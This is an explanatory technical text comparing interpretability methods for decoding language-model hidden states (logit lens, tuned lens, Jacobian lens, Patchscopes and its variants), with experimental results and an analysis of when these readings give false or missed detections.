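### The tuned lens

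Belrose and colleagues introduced the *tuned lens* in 2023 as a correction to the logit lens. For each layer k, it has a matrix Aₖ and a vector bₖ, and it applies them to the hidden state before the usual readout:

tuned lens(hₖ) = softmax(W · norm(Aₖhₖ + bₖ))

Training adjusts Aₖ and bₖ to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and the model's final output distribution. The model stays frozen. If Aₖ is the identity matrix and bₖ is zero, the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens.

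It improves next-token prediction at nearly every depth. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) compared the two lenses on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text, using whole hidden states from GPT-2 Small. The table gives the share of tokens for which each lens ranked the correct next token first.

| Layer (of 12) | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
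| 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The tuned lens's largest gain over the logit lens is 8.2 percentage points, at layer 7. The logit lens is 28.2 points below the model's final accuracy there, so the tuned lens closes about 29% of the gap. At layer 10 it closes 57%. Some of the remaining gap isn't decoding error, because later layers improve the prediction, and even a perfect decoder couldn't recover from layer 7 what the model hasn't yet computed.

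Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tried to determine whether information is missing from a hidden state or present in the wrong form. The test used prompts with one-token answers, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", and whole hidden states from Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google model. The logit lens never ranked the right answer first in the first 16 layers, and its accuracy rose sharply only in the last third of the model. Billa also trained a small MLP to adjust the hidden state before the readout. On sequences like the one above, the MLP reached 91% accuracy at layer 5, whereas the logit lens stayed at zero until layer 18. Tuned lenses made answers appear two to five layers earlier than the logit lens, but did not match the MLP.

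Billa concludes that the remaining gap reflects non-linear encoding, as one would expect from the analysis by Gema and colleagues. However, a trained MLP can also supply answers that the states do not contain. On geography prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", the MLP reached 100% accuracy, although Gemma answered only 60.1% of them correctly. Either the states held many right answers that Gemma did not use, or the MLP learned some of the answers from its training examples. The gap is therefore an uncertain measure of how much the linear lenses miss.

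The tuned lens has a more basic problem for finding bridge entities, which is that it is trained to predict the model's final output. Suppose the state at the last position of "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" holds Lennon and not yet Ono. If states like this one tend to come before the output "Yoko", the map can reduce its training loss by translating the direction for Lennon into "Yoko". The lens would then miss the intermediate entity and falsely detect an answer that the model has not computed yet. Next-token accuracy cannot reveal this fault, because a lens that skipped ahead in this way would score higher.

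### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens* gets its map from the model's own sensitivity instead of training it to match the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it and used it to find "orange" in the citrus experiment. The starting point is a derivative. If one nudges the hidden state at layer k and position t, the final hidden states at that position and all later ones change slightly. The Jacobian matrix ∂hₙ,ₜ′/∂hₖ,ₜ describes how the final state at position t′ changes per unit of nudge, for very small nudges. The lens averages these matrices over positions and over a thousand prompts:

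Jₖ = E[∂hₙ,ₜ′ / ∂hₖ,ₜ], with t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(hₖ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₖhₖ))

Gurnee and colleagues average over many prompts to separate what a vector generally disposes the model to say from how the model uses it in one particular prompt. In the Lennon example, few of the thousand prompts will ask for a spouse, so the average effect of a Lennon direction should favour words about Lennon over "Yoko". Including later positions serves a similar purpose, since a model can hold a concept several words before expressing it. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens returned "halfway" and "done" during the count, although neither word was in the prompt or the output. The readings were noisy, and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model.

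Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse two reasons why the average Jacobian can be wrong. They treat the remaining layers as a function f from a hidden state to the average of the present and future final states. The first reason is non-linear error, which arises because no linear map can reproduce a curved function exactly. The second is non-Gaussian error, which arises because the average slope of f can differ from the slope of the best-fitting linear map when the hidden states do not follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution. A theorem by the statistician Charles Stein implies that the two slopes are equal for Gaussian hidden states.

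A one-number example separates the two errors. Suppose that the remaining layers compute f(h) = h³, whose slope at any point is 3h².

If h follows a standard normal distribution, the average slope of h³ is 3, which is also the slope of the best-fitting line. The average Jacobian is then the best linear map, but it still leaves 40% of the variance of h³ unexplained.

If h is close to −1 half the time and close to 1 the other half, the average slope of h³ is still about 3. But the best line has a slope of about 1, since h³ is close to h at both values. A linear map could be almost perfect here, but the average Jacobian gives a result three times too large. With vectors of several thousand entries, this kind of error can change the direction of the result as well as its length, and so change which words rank first.

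In tests on whole hidden states from Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both errors shrank towards the last layer, as did the measured overall error. This helps explain the noise in early layers. Their formula for the overall error is harder to trust, because it adds the squares of an error in the output and an error in the slope, which are different kinds of quantity. The trend across layers is more informative than the totals.

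Their theorem also weakens the contrast between the Jacobian lens and the tuned lens. If hidden states were Gaussian, the average Jacobian at a single position would equal the least-squares map fitted directly to the final state. That map closely resembles the tuned lens, and it too could skip from Lennon to Ono. Any advantage the Jacobian lens has in finding intermediate concepts would then have to come from its use of later positions, from real states not being Gaussian, or from the difference between the two training objectives.

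Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians. They rebuilt the lens from only the largest 20% and counted the combinations of layer and position at which an expected intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens. Across six tasks, the average count rose from 18.7 to 22.1. But it fell slightly, from 16.6 to 16.4, on the multi-hop questions, which most resemble the Lennon example. The counts also don't measure false detections.

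An informal attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed. The logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers compared in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, a task closer to its intended purpose.

This result should not be given too much weight, because the replication built its maps from 30 sequences, and later 150, instead of a thousand. It also scored upcoming tokens and did not test for intermediate concepts. GPT-2 may be an awkward case for averaging too, because the hidden state at its first position has a far larger norm than those at other positions, as Baroni and colleagues observed in GPT-2 Medium. Leaving the first 32 positions out of the average improved the fitted lens about twentyfold at early layers, but it still did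 worse than the logit lens at every layer. Even so, the fitted map did worse on these models than the logit lens it is supposed to correct, and one should check for this before relying on the map in a new model.

### Applying a fitted map to an update

All the accuracy figures for the two lenses are for whole hidden states. The measurements of normalisation error, erasure and self-repair concern updates, and there is much less evidence on whether a fitted map helps in reading an update.

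The Jacobian lens has a natural interpretation here. The final state at a position is the state after layer k plus all the later updates, so its average Jacobian at that same position can be written as I + Rₖ. The identity matrix I carries the state forward unchanged, and Rₖ is the average reaction of the later layers. For an update c from layer k, this gives

W · Jₖ · c = W · c + W · Rₖ · c

The first term is the ordinary projection, and the second estimates what later layers add or remove. Setting Rₖ to zero leaves only the first term. If later layers reliably remove about 90% of the erased head's output, Rₖ · c is about −0.9c and the total is about 0.1c, which correctly reflects the erasure.

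Sublayer projection would hide this correction, however, because it discards the vector's size. It gives the same list of top tokens for 0.1c and c. To benefit from the map, a researcher has to keep the size of the result, for example by dividing by the scale of the real final state, as direct logit attribution does.

Gema and colleagues tried a fitted map on updates from attention heads in Gemma-3-27B. They scored each update c by wₜ · Aₖ · c, where Aₖ is the matrix from a tuned lens. On this model, attention weights alone had identified sets of heads that were more damaging to disable than those chosen by the projection. The corrected scores closed much of that gap when the researchers disabled many heads, but the uncorrected projection chose more damaging heads when they disabled only a few. The correction also raised the scores of two heads in layer 11 that the plain projection had ranked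 too low to notice, though most high-scoring heads were still in layers 35 to 60. Gema and colleagues conclude that readout errors do not fully explain the anomaly.

The mixed result may be partly because Aₖ is fitted to whole states rather than updates. If two features almost always appear together in whole states but only one affects the output, the map can assign the effect to either and predict equally well. An update may contain only one of the two features, and if the map has assigned the effect to the wrong one, the corrected score will be worse than the raw projection.

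To include non-linear effects, Gema and colleagues ran the model on a prompt without the relevant passage, inserted one head's activation from a run with the passage, and measured how far the answer recovered. This took roughly a hundred times as much computation as the projection. On Gemma-3-12B, several first-layer heads that the projection had ranked highly did not stand out in this test. Later layers may cancel what those heads write, or other heads may do the same job, so that no single one matters much. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

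## How does Patchscopes decode a hidden state?

Patchscopes inserts a hidden state into a second run of a language model, on a prompt designed to make the model express the state's content. The model's own layers then translate the state, whereas the tuned lens uses a fitted map. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Patchscopes*, reasoning that a model that writes fluent text might also be able to describe its own hidden states in words. Because the output can be a whole phrase, it can name things that have no single token in the vocabulary.

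### The procedure and its settings

Take the hidden state at "Imagine" after layer 10 of a 40-layer model. Decoding it takes four steps:

1. Run the model on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and record the state, h.
2. If necessary, pass h through a mapping f, for instance to translate it for a different model.
3. Start a second run on an *inspection prompt*, such as "Tell me facts about x", and replace the state at "x" with f(h) at a chosen *insertion layer*.
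4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and read the most likely next token or a longer continuation.

The replacement changes a single vector. The model processes "x" as an ordinary letter up to the insertion layer. From the next layer on, it processes f(h) at that position instead, and later positions can attend to it.

The second run gets information about the first prompt only through h. But it also has the inspection prompt and what the model learned in training, so it could output Yoko Ono even if h represented only Lennon. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that a successful reading shows the information can be decoded from h with the help of the later computation. The state itself may not store all of it.

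A researcher has to choose the inspection prompt, the position in it, the mapping, the model for the second run, and the insertion layer. Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) give some rules of thumb in an interactive article, *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* They suggest starting with an insertion layer equal to the layer the state came from, moving it earlier for open-ended descriptions, and choosing a position near the end of the prompt. They had no general way to find a good configuration, and more complicated prompts might require trying many.

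The model that receives the hidden state can be larger than the one that produced it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used an affine map to insert states from the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama, into the 13-billion-parameter version. The larger model generally described these states better than the smaller model did. Using a larger model did not help with Pythia, where the smaller model was already better at describing entities than the larger one.

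### Two inspection prompts

The *token identity* prompt consists of repeated words, as in "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?", and the hidden state is inserted at the question mark. Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024) explain in a blog post also titled *Patchscopes* that a model that has learned to continue patterns should repeat whatever is at that position. In their example, the first prompt begins "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret", and they take the state at "It" after layer 4. When they insert it into the token identity prompt, the model outputs "Patchscopes", so the state seems to represent what the pronoun refers to by that layer.

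The next token in this pattern is an arrow, followed by the repeated word, so an output of "->" would reflect only the prompt. The example words can also appear in the output. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses three sets of example words, such as "man, 1135, hello" and "bear, 42, blue", so that a word from one set is less likely to be mistaken for content of the hidden state.

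The *entity description* prompt leads the model to produce a phrase instead of a repetition. It lists "Syria: Country in the Middle East", "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", a description of Samsung as a South Korean electronics company, and finally "x" with no description. When a hidden state replaces "x", the model continues the list with a description.

If the state at "Imagine" represents the performer, the second run might generate "English singer and songwriter". If it represents the song, the run might generate "1971 song by John Lennon", though this output could mention Lennon even if the state held only the song. A longer output gives more detail than a single token, but it also leaves more room for the second run to add facts that weren't in the state.

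### The logit lens as a special case

The residual stream makes it easy to compare this with the logit lens. Suppose the inserted state is at the last position of the inspection prompt, the insertion layer is j, and the model has n layers. The final state at that position is

h′ₙ = f(h) + (a′ⱼ₊₁ + m′ⱼ₊₁) + … + (a′ₙ + m′ₙ)

where a′ and m′ are the attention and MLP updates that the second run computes. The model then applies its usual readout to h′ₙ.

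If j = n, no layers remain and the sum contains only f(h). The inspection prompt has no effect, because no attention sublayer remains to bring in information from it. With no mapping, the result is W · norm(h), which is the logit lens. An affine mapping gives the tuned lens. Inserting a sublayer update c instead of the hidden state, without a mapping, gives W · norm(c), which is the sublayer projection.

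| Method | Inspection prompt | Mapping | Insertion layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Irrelevant | None | Last |
| Tuned lens | Irrelevant | Affine | Last |
| Token identity | Repeated words, then "?" | None | Same as source |
| Attribute extraction | "The largest city in x" | None | Every layer in turn |
| Entity description | Names with descriptions, then "x" | None | Same as source |

Patchscopes and the logit lens therefore differ mainly in how much computation the hidden state goes through before the readout. In a 40-layer model, a state inserted at layer 10 goes through 60 more sublayer updates. These updates may convert information about Lennon from an early-layer form into one that W can decode, possibly through non-linear steps that no fitted linear map can reproduce. They may also add information that h did not contain. Patchscopes still produces its first output token with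 the same final normalisation and unembedding matrix that the logit lens uses.

Some of the information added in the second run comes from other positions in the inspection prompt, through attention. Banayeeanzade and colleagues remove this contribution in iLens, which sends a state through the remaining layers without a second prompt and lets it attend only to itself. They compared iLens with Patchscopes by decoding states at image positions in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes both images and text. Averaged over layers and five tasks, the expected word, such as an object's colour or type, was among the ten highest-scoring tokens 54.7% of the time with iLens and 25.1% with Patchscopes.

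This suggests that the remaining layers can translate a state without any examples in a prompt. However, iLens also shrinks the updates from the last fifth of the layers, to stop them from turning the state into a next-token prediction, so the isolation alone may not explain the difference. Patchscopes' results also depend on the prompt, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues used only the default one.

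### Predicting the model's next token

In their first experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested whether the token identity prompt could recover the model's next-token prediction from an intermediate state. They ran the test on Llama 2 (13 billion parameters), Vicuna (13 billion), Pythia (12 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion), using 2,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models.

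Precision and surprisal measure how well each decoder's top token matches the model's final output. Precision is the share of passages for which the decoder's top token was also the final output's top token. Surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability that the final output gave to the decoder's top token. When the top tokens differ, surprisal distinguishes a plausible alternative from a token with very low probability.

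From layer 10 upwards, Patchscopes beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens on all four models, with gains of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. Below layer 10, all three methods did poorly. Patchscopes was no better than the logit lens there, and the tuned lens was slightly ahead. Ghandeharioun and colleagues expected the poor results because the early layers are still adding information from the rest of the passage to the hidden state.

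In the comparison at layers above 10, Patchscopes uses more computation than the logit lens. At layer 20 of a 40-layer model, the logit lens decodes the state immediately, whereas Patchscopes runs it through the remaining 20 layers. The same layers produced the prediction in the original run, and only the surrounding text has changed. The result therefore shows that the later layers can often finish the prediction without more information from the original passage, but not that the state already contained the finished prediction.

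The examples in the prompt also seem to help. As a control on Llama 2, Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept the state in its original position but inserted it at the end of a prompt made of padding tokens and one ordinary token. This worked less well overall than the prompt of repeated words. Five random choices of repeated words gave similar results, particularly in the upper layers.

The tuned lens in this experiment was a simplified version. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted the affine map by linear regression, minimising the squared distance to the final hidden state instead of the divergence from the final output distribution. Squared distance penalises two errors of the same size equally, even if one barely affects the logits and the other changes the top token. The regression also used only 10,000 training examples. Hidden states in Llama 2 13B have 5,120 entries, so it estimated 5,121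 coefficients for each entry of the final state and may have fitted a lot of noise. A better-trained tuned lens might have come closer to Patchscopes.

The experiment also scores a decoder on whether it recovers the model's prediction, rather than on whether it finds what the hidden state contains, so it would count finding Lennon at "Imagine" as an error. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) reuses the token identity prompt to look for intermediate answers, and notes that the prompt's original purpose doesn't perfectly match this one.

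### Extracting attributes

The second experiment tested more directly what a hidden state contains. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took facts such as the largest city in the United States and found passages that mentioned the subject, here "United States". They recorded the hidden state at the subject's last token ("States") and inserted it at the "x" in "The largest city in x". The decoder succeeded if "New York City" appeared anywhere in the next 20 tokens.

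Slides for *Patchscopes* by Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues give an example with the baseball player Thurman Munson. The inspection prompt was "In their sport, the position played by x". The continuation included "the Yankees' catcher, was the most important position on the field", and counts as correct because it contains "catcher".

The experiment used GPT-J and kept only facts that GPT-J could produce from an ordinary prompt. It compared Patchscopes with a logistic regression probe for each layer, trained to pick the answer from those in its training data. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the layers the states came from.

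| Relation | Probe | Patchscopes | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's CEO | 5.0 | 47.8 | Patchscopes |
| Food's country | 5.1 | 63.8 | Patchscopes |
| Task done by a tool | 10.1 | 48.1 | Patchscopes |
| Country's currency | 17.7 | 51.0 | Patchscopes |
| Fruit's outside colour | 35.5 | 71.0 | Patchscopes |
| Substance's phase | 73.8 | 91.9 | Patchscopes |
| Object's broader category | 65.6 | 54.8 | Probe |
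| Fruit's inside colour | 37.4 | 38.0 | Neither |
| Star's constellation | 17.5 | 18.4 | Neither |
| Product's company | 58.9 | 63.2 | Neither |
| Athlete's position | 75.9 | 72.2 | Neither |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8 | 46.3 | Neither |

Patchscopes was significantly better than the probe on six of the 12 tasks and significantly worse on one. It consistently did better on states from early layers, and it did worse almost only on states from late layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that late states have shifted towards predicting the next token, which makes attributes of the subject harder to extract.

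Some of the largest gaps between Patchscopes and the probe may be due more to the probe's training data than to the hidden states. A probe can return only answers that were in its training data, which severely limits it when the answer is a company's CEO, since nearly every company has a different one. The tool task had only 54 source prompts for 12 possible answers, according to Caciularu and Ghandeharioun. Patchscopes has the advantage of not needing labelled data, but the experiment does not show that it would beat a probe trained on enough of it.

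The scoring also favoured Patchscopes. For each hidden state, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried every insertion layer and counted Patchscopes as correct if any of them produced the answer, while the probe got one guess. GPT-J has 28 layers, so Patchscopes had up to 28 attempts of 20 tokens each. If each attempt had a 5% chance of including the answer by luck, and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 76% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller, because neighbouring insertion layers are likely to give similar text. It could be largest for questions with few possible answers, such as solid, liquid and gas.

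This way of scoring is reasonable for finding out whether an answer can be recovered at all, but less informative about how reliable a single reading is. A researcher decoding an unfamiliar state may get "Lennon" from three insertion layers and something else from the other 25, and has no answer key to check them against. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also report success rates for fixed pairs of layers, which were highest when both the source and insertion layers were early or in the middle.

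The Patchscopes experiment on correcting two-hop answers used an even looser scoring rule, which counted a question as correct if any pair of source and insertion layers produced the right answer. Vicuna 13B has 40 layers, so this rule allows up to 1,600 attempts per question. Accuracy on 46 questions was 50%, compared with 19.6% for a single ordinary attempt.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues reran six of the attribute tasks on newer models, using a plain prompt about each subject instead of sampled passages. They still counted an answer as correct if any insertion layer produced it, which meant trying 480 combinations of source and insertion layers per task. Patchscopes averaged 38% on Llama 3.1 8B and 27% on Ministral 8B. When the same models were given the original text and the question, without an inserted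 hidden state, they averaged 64% and 68%. Success on these tasks therefore doesn't require information that only the hidden state can provide.

The results were also hard to reproduce exactly. When Li and colleagues ran the Llama experiments one after another instead of in parallel on separate processors, the Patchscopes average rose from 38% to 49%. They attribute the change to non-determinism.

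### Reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" layer by layer

In the third experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the entity description prompt to follow how a model works out who or what a name refers to. They ran Vicuna 13B on "Diana, Princess of Wales", recorded the state at "Wales" after each of the early layers, and inserted each state at the same layer of the second run. The descriptions changed as follows:

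| Layer | Generated description | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" | Wales |
| 3 | "Country in Europe" | Wales |
| 4 | A title for queens, reigning or by marriage | Some royal title |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife | Princess of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, with her dates and first husband | Diana |

The descriptions seem to incorporate the name from back to front. This is consistent with how attention works, since "Wales" comes last and its position can attend to the earlier words. The logit lens could not show this progression because it returns single tokens.

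The reading at layer 6 is still ambiguous, because a state that held only "Princess of Wales" might also make the second run describe Diana, who is probably the best-known holder of the title. The generic description at layer 5 is evidence against this, because it did not include her name. A better check would be to give the model the name of a different Princess of Wales and see whether the description changes to match.

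Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the test on 400 entities, half very popular and half obscure. They compared the descriptions with short ones from Wikipedia using ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Scores were much higher for popular entities. Scores rose over roughly the first five layers and then slowly fell, and the researchers suggest that traces of the original "x" may cause the decline.

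ROUGE-L measures how closely a description matches Wikipedia's, so it measures decoding error only indirectly. At layer 1, "Country in the United Kingdom" may be an accurate reading of a state that so far represents only Wales, but it scores low because the Wikipedia description is of Diana. A description could also match Wikipedia closely because the second run supplied most of the facts.

The second run can add content of its own, as the earliest readings show. For "Will Smith", the state at "Smith" after layer 1 gave the Smithsonian museum in Vicuna 13B and the gun maker Smith & Wesson in Pythia 12B. The generated text started partway through the name, with "sonian" in Vicuna and "& Wesson" in Pythia. The second run was completing the word "Smith", so the museum and the gun maker probably came from that completion and not from the hidden state. By layer 3, both models described the actor.

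## When does Patchscopes misreport what a state contains?

The text that Patchscopes generates depends on the inserted hidden state, the inspection prompt, and what the second model learned in training. The prompt or the training can supply a claim that a reader wrongly attributes to the state, which is a false detection. They can also keep information in the state from appearing in the text, which is a missed detection. Trying many settings and counting a success in any of them produces more false detections. The table sorts these errors by cause.

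| Cause | False detections | Missed detections |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers add knowledge | A state holding only Lennon yields "Yoko Ono" | Not a typical result |
| Familiar associations win | A common answer replaces the right one | An unusual fact in the state does not appear |
| The inspection prompt interferes | Content comes from the prompt's other words | Traces of the placeholder mask the state |
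| The inserted content is weak | The second run fills the gap with something unrelated | The content does not appear |
| Any success among many tries counts | Lucky guesses count as readings | Fewer than with a single try |

### Knowledge added after the insertion

Patchscopes can produce an answer that the inserted state didn't contain. Suppose the state at "Imagine" contains information about Lennon but not about Yoko Ono. If a researcher inserts it at "x" in the inspection prompt "The spouse of x is", the model can still output "Yoko Ono". In the remaining layers, attention can carry the information about Lennon to the last word, and an MLP can then retrieve Ono, much as it would if the prompt had named Lennon.

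Ghandeharioun and colleagues' claim that the information "can be decoded" from the state is cautious enough to allow for this. If changing "Imagine" to "Space Oddity" changes the output to David Bowie's wife, the state must have carried the difference, because it is the only link between the two runs. But it may have carried only the performer, or even the title of the song. The reading does not establish that the first run had retrieved Ono by that layer, or that it ever would.

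The risk of misreporting depends on the inspection prompt. With "The spouse of x is", the model has to work out the spouse itself, whereas with the token identity prompt it only has to repeat a word. "Yoko" would therefore be better evidence that the state contains Ono if it came from the token identity prompt.

Li and colleagues tested which model's knowledge the descriptions reflect by giving one model facts that the other lacked. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 36,000 biographies and interviews. They recorded this model's hidden states on the prompt "My name is" followed by a person's name, then inserted them into a Llama model without this fine-tuning, using prompts such as "The favorite food of x".

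In one version, everything was made up, including the countries and the sports. When prompted directly, the fine-tuned model completed 50% to 92% of the facts, depending on the attribute. Patchscopes recovered none of them. These may not all be missed detections, because the state at a person's name need not contain their favourite food. The model may retrieve the food only when prompted for it.

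Another version used realistic names but shuffled the attributes, so that Mohammad Aziz, for example, went from Pakistan and cricket to France and skiing. The Patchscopes outputs matched the original, stereotypical attributes more often than the ones the fine-tuned model had learned (39% versus 10% for music genres, and 41% versus 24% for sports). The states may also have contained the stereotypes, since Llama had associations with these names before the fine-tuning.

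A reversed experiment rules that out. Li and colleagues took states from a Llama model that had not been trained on the made-up people and inserted those states into one that had. Patchscopes gave the correct answer 24% to 50% of the time, although the states could not have contained it. Some of these correct answers were probably luck, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and the scoring allowed many tries. Still, a perfectly faithful decoder would have scored close to zero.

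These experiments use two models with different knowledge, while most applications of Patchscopes use the same model for both runs. When the model is the same, the second run can't add facts that the model doesn't know, but it can still add facts that the state doesn't contain.

Patchscopes can sometimes pass on a fact that the second model lacks. In another test, the first prompt described a person by their shuffled attributes and ended with "Their name is". The second model had learned the same names with different attributes, so it could not infer the name from the description. When given states from the first model's last two layers, it produced part of the correct name 14% of the time, but never the full name. At those layers the first model was already about to output the person's first name, and Li and colleagues suggest the logit lens would be a better tool for this purpose.

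### Familiar associations that override the state

The second run may return a more common answer even if the state holds the right one. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Faithful-Patchscopes* with the sentence "Here is a purple broccoli". When they insert the state at "broccoli" into "The color of x is green or purple?", the model answers "green".

To measure how often this happens, Gong and colleagues took 1,146 nouns from an image-labelling dataset and found the two colours that appear most often with each noun in a large collection of web text. The first prompt always gave the noun its second most common colour. Without that context, each model chose the most common colour for some nouns, whichever option came first. These nouns, which they call the biased subset, numbered between 166 and 516 depending on the model. The four models were chat or instruction-tuned versions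 of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 4B.

Faithfulness here means the share of answers that give the colour from the first prompt. It was 18.84% lower on average for the biased nouns than for the others, with drops of 11.84% to 28.47% across models. On the biased nouns, all four models scored below the 50% expected from choosing randomly between the two options. Nouns that appear much more often with one colour than with the other were more likely to be biased, but this frequency gap was a weak predictor, scoring 0.58 to 0.62 where 0.5 is chance.

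If the state holds "purple", answering "green" is a missed detection. Gong and colleagues chose the layer for each model partly by using a logit lens to check that the states favoured the stated colour over the usual one on average across the dataset, so some individual states may not have held the stated colour. It is less clear whether "green" is also a false detection, because a state for broccoli may well represent its usual colour too.

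Their correction, BALOR (Bias Alignment through Logit Recalibration), estimates the model's habit and subtracts it. It runs the inspection prompt again with the actual noun in place of "x" and no inserted state, as in "The color of broccoli is green or purple?" With l for the logits from the run with the inserted state and l* for those from the run without it, the corrected distribution is

p = softmax((1 + α) l − α l*)

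where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose "purple" is 1 logit behind "green" with the inserted state and 3 behind without it. The state has then moved the balance 2 logits towards purple, though not far enough to change the answer. BALOR adds α times that movement, which gives −1 + 2α, so purple wins once α exceeds 0.5.

The table gives the percentage of faithful answers on the biased colour nouns. In the first two columns of results, the prompt offered two colours. In the last two, it gave examples of other nouns with their colours and left the answer open.

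| Model | Two options | With BALOR | Open answer | With BALOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.1 | 49.4 | 5.4 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.1 | 71.7 | 14.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.4 | 56.4 | 11.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.2 | 73.5 | 18.4 | 68.9 |

Gong and colleagues also tested associations between people or jobs and gender, birthplace, religion and age. BALOR equalled or beat ordinary Patchscopes in all 32 comparisons, which covered these four subjects, four models and two prompt styles. Instructing the model to use only evidence from the input was much less reliable. On the open gender questions, this instruction raised Llama 2's score from 34.9% to 82.1%, compared with 37.7% for BALOR, but on the two-option gender questions it cut Qwen3's score from 34.8% to 8.7%.

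The less common answer was correct in every test case, so a method that merely pushed the model towards unusual answers would also have scored well. These results therefore do not show that BALOR makes readings more accurate in general. Suppose the first prompt describes a green broccoli, and "purple" is 2 logits behind "green" when its state is inserted, compared with 3 for the ordinary word. The corrected difference is −2 + α, so BALOR would wrongly return "purple" for any α above 2, and Gong and colleagues tried values up to 4. A fair test would include both green and purple broccoli.

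BALOR also requires choosing a word to replace "x". This is easy for "broccoli", but at "Imagine" the prompt contains the song title, while the content in question is the performer, John Lennon. Subtracting the model's biases about "Imagine" would not remove its biases about Lennon.

### Interference from the inspection prompt

Attention can also bring in content from the inspection prompt's other words. Banayeeanzade and colleagues designed iLens to avoid this problem. In the broccoli test, "green" and "purple" both appear in the prompt, so the model can copy either without finding it in the state. Gong and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options to cancel any preference for the first or second.

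Small changes to the prompt's wording can completely change the reading. Li and colleagues took a layer 15 state from Llama as it processed a text about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin. With the prompt "The official currency of x", the second run described the dirham of the United Arab Emirates. With "The national currency of x", it mentioned a peso and the central bank of the Philippines, and with "What is the official currency? x", it gave the Dominican peso. The state was the same each time, so the differences must have come from the prompts. On average, rewording lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, but accuracy with a single choice of layers was already so low (about 12% in a similar test) that it had little room to fall.

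The placeholder can also cause errors. If the state is inserted at layer 20, later words in the prompt can attend to the original "x" during the first 20 layers. In "The spouse of x is", the word "is" then carries information about the letter "x" before the state is inserted. Putting "x" last in the prompt only partly solves this. The first output token then comes directly from the position with the inserted state, but each later token passes through all the layers and can still attend to the original "x" in the first 20. The placeholder therefore has more opportunities to affect a long description than a single word.

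Inserting the state earlier leaves less of a trace, but the early layers may not be able to process a vector from the middle of the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), reports that an untrained copy of a model gives nonsensical descriptions when it receives a mid-to-late hidden state in place of a word embedding. They address this by training the copy to handle such vectors. Without training, Patchscopes can reduce one problem only by making the other worse, and the best insertion layer may differ between states.

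### Content too weak to surface

Patchscopes often fails to describe the updates that sublayers add to the hidden state. Jacobi and Niv (2025), in *Superscopes*, found that it almost never gave a meaningful description of an MLP update, even when the hidden states just before and after the update were easy to interpret. For one MLP update at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales", it returned "Tesla, Car Company". They suggest that such updates are too weak to be interpreted in the second run, so they multiply them by a factor α before inserting them. With this change, Patchscopes returned "Royalty Title of a Woman" for the update at "Wales".

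Superscopes decodes MLP outputs, whole hidden states and the stream just before an MLP. Jacobi and Niv leave attention outputs for future work. In another example, an MLP output at the last token of "Red Hot Chili Peppers" was decoded as "Chemical Compound" with α = 3, "Rock band" with α = 9 and "Band from California" with α = 12.

The inserted vector's length matters because each sublayer adds its update to the unnormalised stream, even though it normalises the stream before reading it. With RMSNorm, the first attention sublayer after the insertion computes the same update at that position whatever α is. If the inserted vector has length 1 and the update has length 5 at right angles to it, the sum points almost entirely along the update, with a cosine similarity of only 0.20 to the inserted vector. With α = 10, the similarity is 0.89. Amplification thus makes the inserted content less affected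 by what the second run adds. It would not help sublayer projection in a Llama model, because that projection discards the update's size.

Amplification multiplies the whole vector by the same factor, so it cannot separate Lennon from stronger content in the same hidden state. If the state represents the song title five times as strongly as Lennon, the ratio is still five to one afterwards. Jacobi and Niv describe amplification as strengthening weak features, but it strengthens the others by the same factor. It can still help when the second run overwhelms the whole vector.

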